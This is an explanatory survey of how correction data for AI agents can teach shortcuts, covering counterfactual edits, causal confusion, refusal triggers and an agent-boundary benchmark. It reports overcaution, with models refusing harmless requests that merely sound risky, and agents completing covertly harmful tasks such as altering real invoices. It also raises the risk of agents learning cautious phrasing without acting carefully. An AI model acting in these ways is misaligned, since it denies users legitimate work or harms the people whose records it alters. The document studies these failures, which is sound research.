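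Asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the change, because the charter model discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often with and without the conflicting examples. The setting is artificial, and the earlier documents had much less effect with reinforcement learning than with imitation, so the percentages may not apply to real agents.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports a similar result for examples in a model's prompt. Examples that fit only one rule led to higher accuracy than the same number of examples that fit several.

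### Flipping the label with a small edit

Researchers who train text classifiers have tried to remove such ambiguity with *counterfactually augmented data*, which includes texts that people have minimally edited so that the correct label changes. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from three stars to eight.

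The table shows the accuracy of one type of neural network, a bidirectional LSTM.

| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,700 original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,700 edited reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both sets | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| 3,400 original reviews | 80.4% | 59.6% |

Doubling the number of original reviews barely improved performance on the edited ones, so the improvement from combining the sets came from the edits. Simpler classifiers trained on only one of the sets used "horror" to predict a negative review and "romantic" to predict a positive one. The workers had no reason to edit those words, so in the combined set each appeared about equally often under both labels and no longer predicted either.

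Even with these instructions, a review rarely had one obvious minimal edit. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers and compared which words they changed. The overlap averaged 25.5% and fell to 16.2% for the longest reviews. An agent's trajectory is usually much longer than a film review, so two annotators will probably correct it differently too.

The workers changed part of each review so that a different answer became right, whereas a correction pair keeps the input fixed and changes the answer. The pair shows that deleting the cache is better than deleting the backups on this server, but not which fact about the server makes it better. For agents, the closest equivalent of an edited review is the server with reversed retention rules.

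Researchers have since used language models to write the edits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds the phrases most closely tied to one label and generates examples where they have a conflicting label. *PlanGuard* (2026) applies the idea to plans for household robots and other embodied agents. It pairs each risky task with a base version that differs in one factor, either the instruction or a feature of the surroundings.

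### What narrow edits leave out

The benefits of edited data were less reliable than the first results suggested. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports experiments on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding edited pairs helped no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and it sometimes made models less robust on difficult examples.

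Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose the first sentence in a pair describes two children eating pizza, and the second correctly says that the two children are eating something. An editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence. A model trained on the original and edited pairs can learn to look only at the verb. It will then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two children" to "three children" instead.

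They also analyse a linear classifier in which some features are always informative and others are misleading in new data. Editing only some of the informative features makes the rest look irrelevant. If the edited features carry a share $q$ of the useful signal, the paper's definitions give these errors relative to an ideal classifier:

$$\text{with narrow edits: } \frac{1-q}{2(1+q)}, \qquad \text{with no edits: } \frac{1}{6}.$$

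The edits therefore do more harm than good when they cover less than half the signal. (The paper puts the threshold at about 77%, which doesn't follow from its printed definitions.)

In experiments on SNLI, Joshi and He sorted the edits by type and trained models on one type at a time. Models trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79% on new edits of that type but 55% on edits that added or removed a negation. Models trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 69% on the negation edits. Accuracy on a different dataset rose as the training data included more types of edit, even though the total number of examples stayed the same.

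The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. Editors often create a contradiction by adding a word such as "not", so the edited data linked negation even more closely to contradiction. On test examples where negation did not signal a contradiction, training on the edited data gave accuracy about eight points lower than training on ordinary data.

The same could happen with corrections for agents. If every correction in a training set depends on a retention file, the model may learn to check such files and still ignore a message in which the owner withdraws approval. If every correction puts "Let me be careful" before the safe action, the model may learn to write the phrase more reliably than it learns to act carefully.

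One remedy is to make the edits less minimal. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser edits that changed more of the wording. In some settings, these worked better for training sentiment classifiers than minimal edits written by people. That is some evidence against always choosing the smallest correction, although it comes from classifying texts, not training agents.

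Another option is to add pairs whose correct verdict is a tie. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does this for models that score answers, because an edit meant to change one quality often also changes irrelevant ones. Training on ties teaches the model to ignore those differences.

### Copying the brake light

An agent that learns by imitation can also learn to rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car that learns to drive from camera images, which include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model can predict the driver's actions very well by braking whenever the light is on, but on the road it will fail to brake for a pedestrian because the light isn't on yet. If the dashboard is covered during training, the same kind of model learns to brake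 for the pedestrian.

This problem is almost the reverse of the imitation gap, in which the learner lacks a fact that its teacher knows. Here the learner sees everything it needs, but it also sees a misleading cue.

de Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which one model saw the car's recent path and another did not. The model with the extra information predicted held-out driving data better. When it drove, however, it covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied widely. A low error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the right rule.

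Language-model agents face this problem at every step because they see their own earlier actions. In a set of corrections like D, the agent opens a text file before every safe deletion. A model could learn that any deletion is acceptable once it has opened a file, whatever the file contains.

De Haan and colleagues test a suspected cause by changing it and seeing whether the expert behaves differently. For example, switching on the brake light doesn't make a human driver brake. Their method trains one network that can use any subset of its inputs, then finds the right subset by consulting an expert or trying the resulting policies. For the disk-space agent, a developer can change only the contents of RETENTION.txt and see whether the agent deletes something different.

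More data of the same kind may not help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot controller for which copying part of the input solves the imitation problem exactly, so no number of similar examples would remove the shortcut. It also notes that researchers have fixed individual cases of causal confusion but have not shown that any fix works in another case.

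Preference training has the same weakness. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of robots that learned reward functions from people's choices between trajectories. Causal confusion occurred in all three tasks, even with many comparisons.

### Words that trigger refusal

Refusal training shows how easily a model learns to associate a behaviour with harmless cues. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took requests that a model had learned to refuse and removed only the harmful part. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one for help accessing the cabinet legally and securely. Before refusal training, a version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them.

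The usual remedy is to mix in ordinary harmless requests. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 of these with 248 that closely matched the harmful training requests.

| Harmless examples in training | Maths questions refused | Database questions refused | Harmless but sensitive-sounding requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No refusal training | 0% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
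| About 22,000 generic | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched | 1.0% | 5.4% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The matched examples were far more effective, although there were about 90 times fewer of them. But they also led the model to answer more harmful requests, and it still refused most sensitive-sounding requests. The study detected refusals by keyword, which is crude, but the differences on maths and database questions are too large for that to explain.

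*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) suggests a reason for the spread. Each training step affects the model's responses to other prompts in proportion to how similarly the model represents them, and it represents prompts that only look toxic very similarly to toxic ones. If many corrections for tasks involving backups end in a refusal, as A does, a model could start refusing harmless questions about backups.

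### Four versions of one task

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents respond to what is permitted or to what looks dangerous. Each task has four versions with the same tools and broadly the same workflow.

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looks routine | Easy benign | Covert malicious |
| Looks risky | Hard benign | Openly harmful |

One set of tasks involves a $50,000 invoice from a single supplier. In the hard-benign version, the user asks the agent to "inject a fabricated invoice" into a budget log, but the log stays in an isolated test environment. In the covert version, the user describes audit preparation and "internal alignment", but the agent would alter an invoice in real financial records. An agent that judges by wording alone will refuse the harmless request and carry out the harmful one.

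Yang and colleagues ran 1,000 such sets on 17 systems. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the routine-looking forbidden actions but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking permitted tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked 99.9% and completed 40.4%. The standard version of Qwen3.8-27B blocked 97.4% and completed 37.1%, while a version with its refusals removed blocked 66.4% and completed 90.2%. Making a model generally more or less cautious seems to reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

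These figures probably exaggerate how often agents refuse permitted work in practice. One hard-benign request asks the agent to "penetrate" a school's bulletin system to praise a student, and few real users write that way. The helpfulness scores are also noisy, since when several people scored the same run on a four-point scale, they chose the same score only about half the time. Even so, the contrast is useful because a system could reach a high blocking rate by reacting to wording.

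### An editor that corrects in both directions

Yang and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model to edit an agent's thoughts before it acts, using the same interface as Thought-Aligner. The training data contain three kinds of example. If a thought is safe and useful, the target leaves it unchanged. If it would lead to a forbidden action, the target blocks or redirects it. If it refuses permitted work, the target resumes the work. Each correction is meant to be the smallest edit that changes the judgement while keeping the agent's existing plan.

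On average across ten systems, the editor raised completion of permitted tasks that look risky by 18.2 points and blocking of forbidden actions that look routine by 5.4 points. The table shows four of the systems before and after.

| System | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden actions blocked | Safe runs across all four versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% → 57.8% | 99.5% → 99.5% | 99.4% → 95.5% |
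| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% → 58.9% | 91.2% → 95.9% | 93.1% → 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.0% → 63.0% | 82.2% → 97.0% | 93.2% → 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% → 68.4% | 99.5% → 99.3% | 99.4% → 99.4% |

GPT-5.5's overall safety fell by 3.9 points. Its blocking rate on the covert tasks did not change, so the drop came from the other three versions, where safety fell by about five points on average. An agent that attempts more work has more chances to make a risky tool call. A developer who looked only at the covert tasks would have missed the drop.

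In the student-bulletin tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash originally refused to publish the praise and then published a mocking piece based on cultural stereotypes. With the editor, it published the praise and refused to write the mockery.

Much of GPT-5.5's gain did not depend on the corrections. Adding the editor before it was trained on them raised completion from 28.7% to 46.7%, though blocking fell to 87.6%. Training raised completion by another 11 points and restored the blocking rate. The released seven-billion-parameter Thought-Aligner raised completion only to 32.6%. This may be partly because its published training data correct unsafe thoughts but not needless refusals, though the two editors also differ in size and in their other training data.

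Only the editor learned from these corrections, as the agents' weights stayed the same. Training an agent directly on the same data might work differently. The experiments and appendices don't compare these corrections with larger ones, so the results don't show that keeping them small helped. No ablation removes the unchanged examples to measure their effect.

### Building matched cases

A correction set should include *matched cases*, in which the task looks the same but a different fact calls for a different action. For the disk-space run, a developer can copy the server, reverse the retention rules and replay the task. On both servers, the agent should open RETENTION.txt right after the listing, then delete the cache on one server and the backups on the other.

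A short calculation shows why this rules out the shortcuts. Let $m$ be the amount by which DPO has shifted the model's preference towards deleting the cache over deleting the backups, relative to the reference model and multiplied by $\beta$. With only the original server, the loss $-\log \sigma(m)$ can approach zero under any of the shortcuts. Now add the reversed server. If the shift ignores the contents of the file, it is the same on both servers, and the average loss is

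$$\frac{1}{2}\big[-\log \sigma(m) - \log \sigma(-m)\big] \geq \log 2 \approx 0.693.$$

That is the loss before training. Training can improve on it only if the model responds to the difference between the two files.

The difference has to be visible before the agent acts, so a developer can't build matched cases from C, which never opens the file. Sometimes the agent needs no extra step, because the deciding fact is already in the request. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) gives the example of a phone agent that may send a message if the user asked it to, but not if the user asked only for a draft.

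Developers also need cases where surface details change but the right action stays the same. For example, they could rename the two directories /data1 and /data2 and keep the original rules, so the agent should still delete the cache. If the training set contains only reversals, the model may learn to treat every small difference as a reason to change its action.

The same cases can test the trained agent if the developer sets some aside. Liu and colleagues count a pair as passed only if the agent takes the right action on both sides. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability $p$ on each side passes a pair with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. It would pass all of five independent pairs less than 0.1% of the time. In 97 of the 263 pairs in their benchmark, the deciding fact appears only after the agent uses a tool, as it does when the disk-space agent opens RETENTION.txt.

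Not every correction seems to need a matched case, since 2% of examples changed behaviour in the dispatcher experiment and 248 examples reduced needless refusals. But people should check the targets in matched cases by hand, because one wrong target has more influence there than elsewhere. The cases should also vary in what decides the answer, such as a retention file, the owner's approval or whether another team uses the directory.

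Testing on one kind of deciding fact that was left out of training would also help. Baines and colleagues trained a model on example decisions that covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. The model learned those five almost perfectly but followed the other two only 53% of the time, even though it had read documents describing them. A developer who trains only on retention files should expect a similar gap when the deciding fact is a message from the owner.
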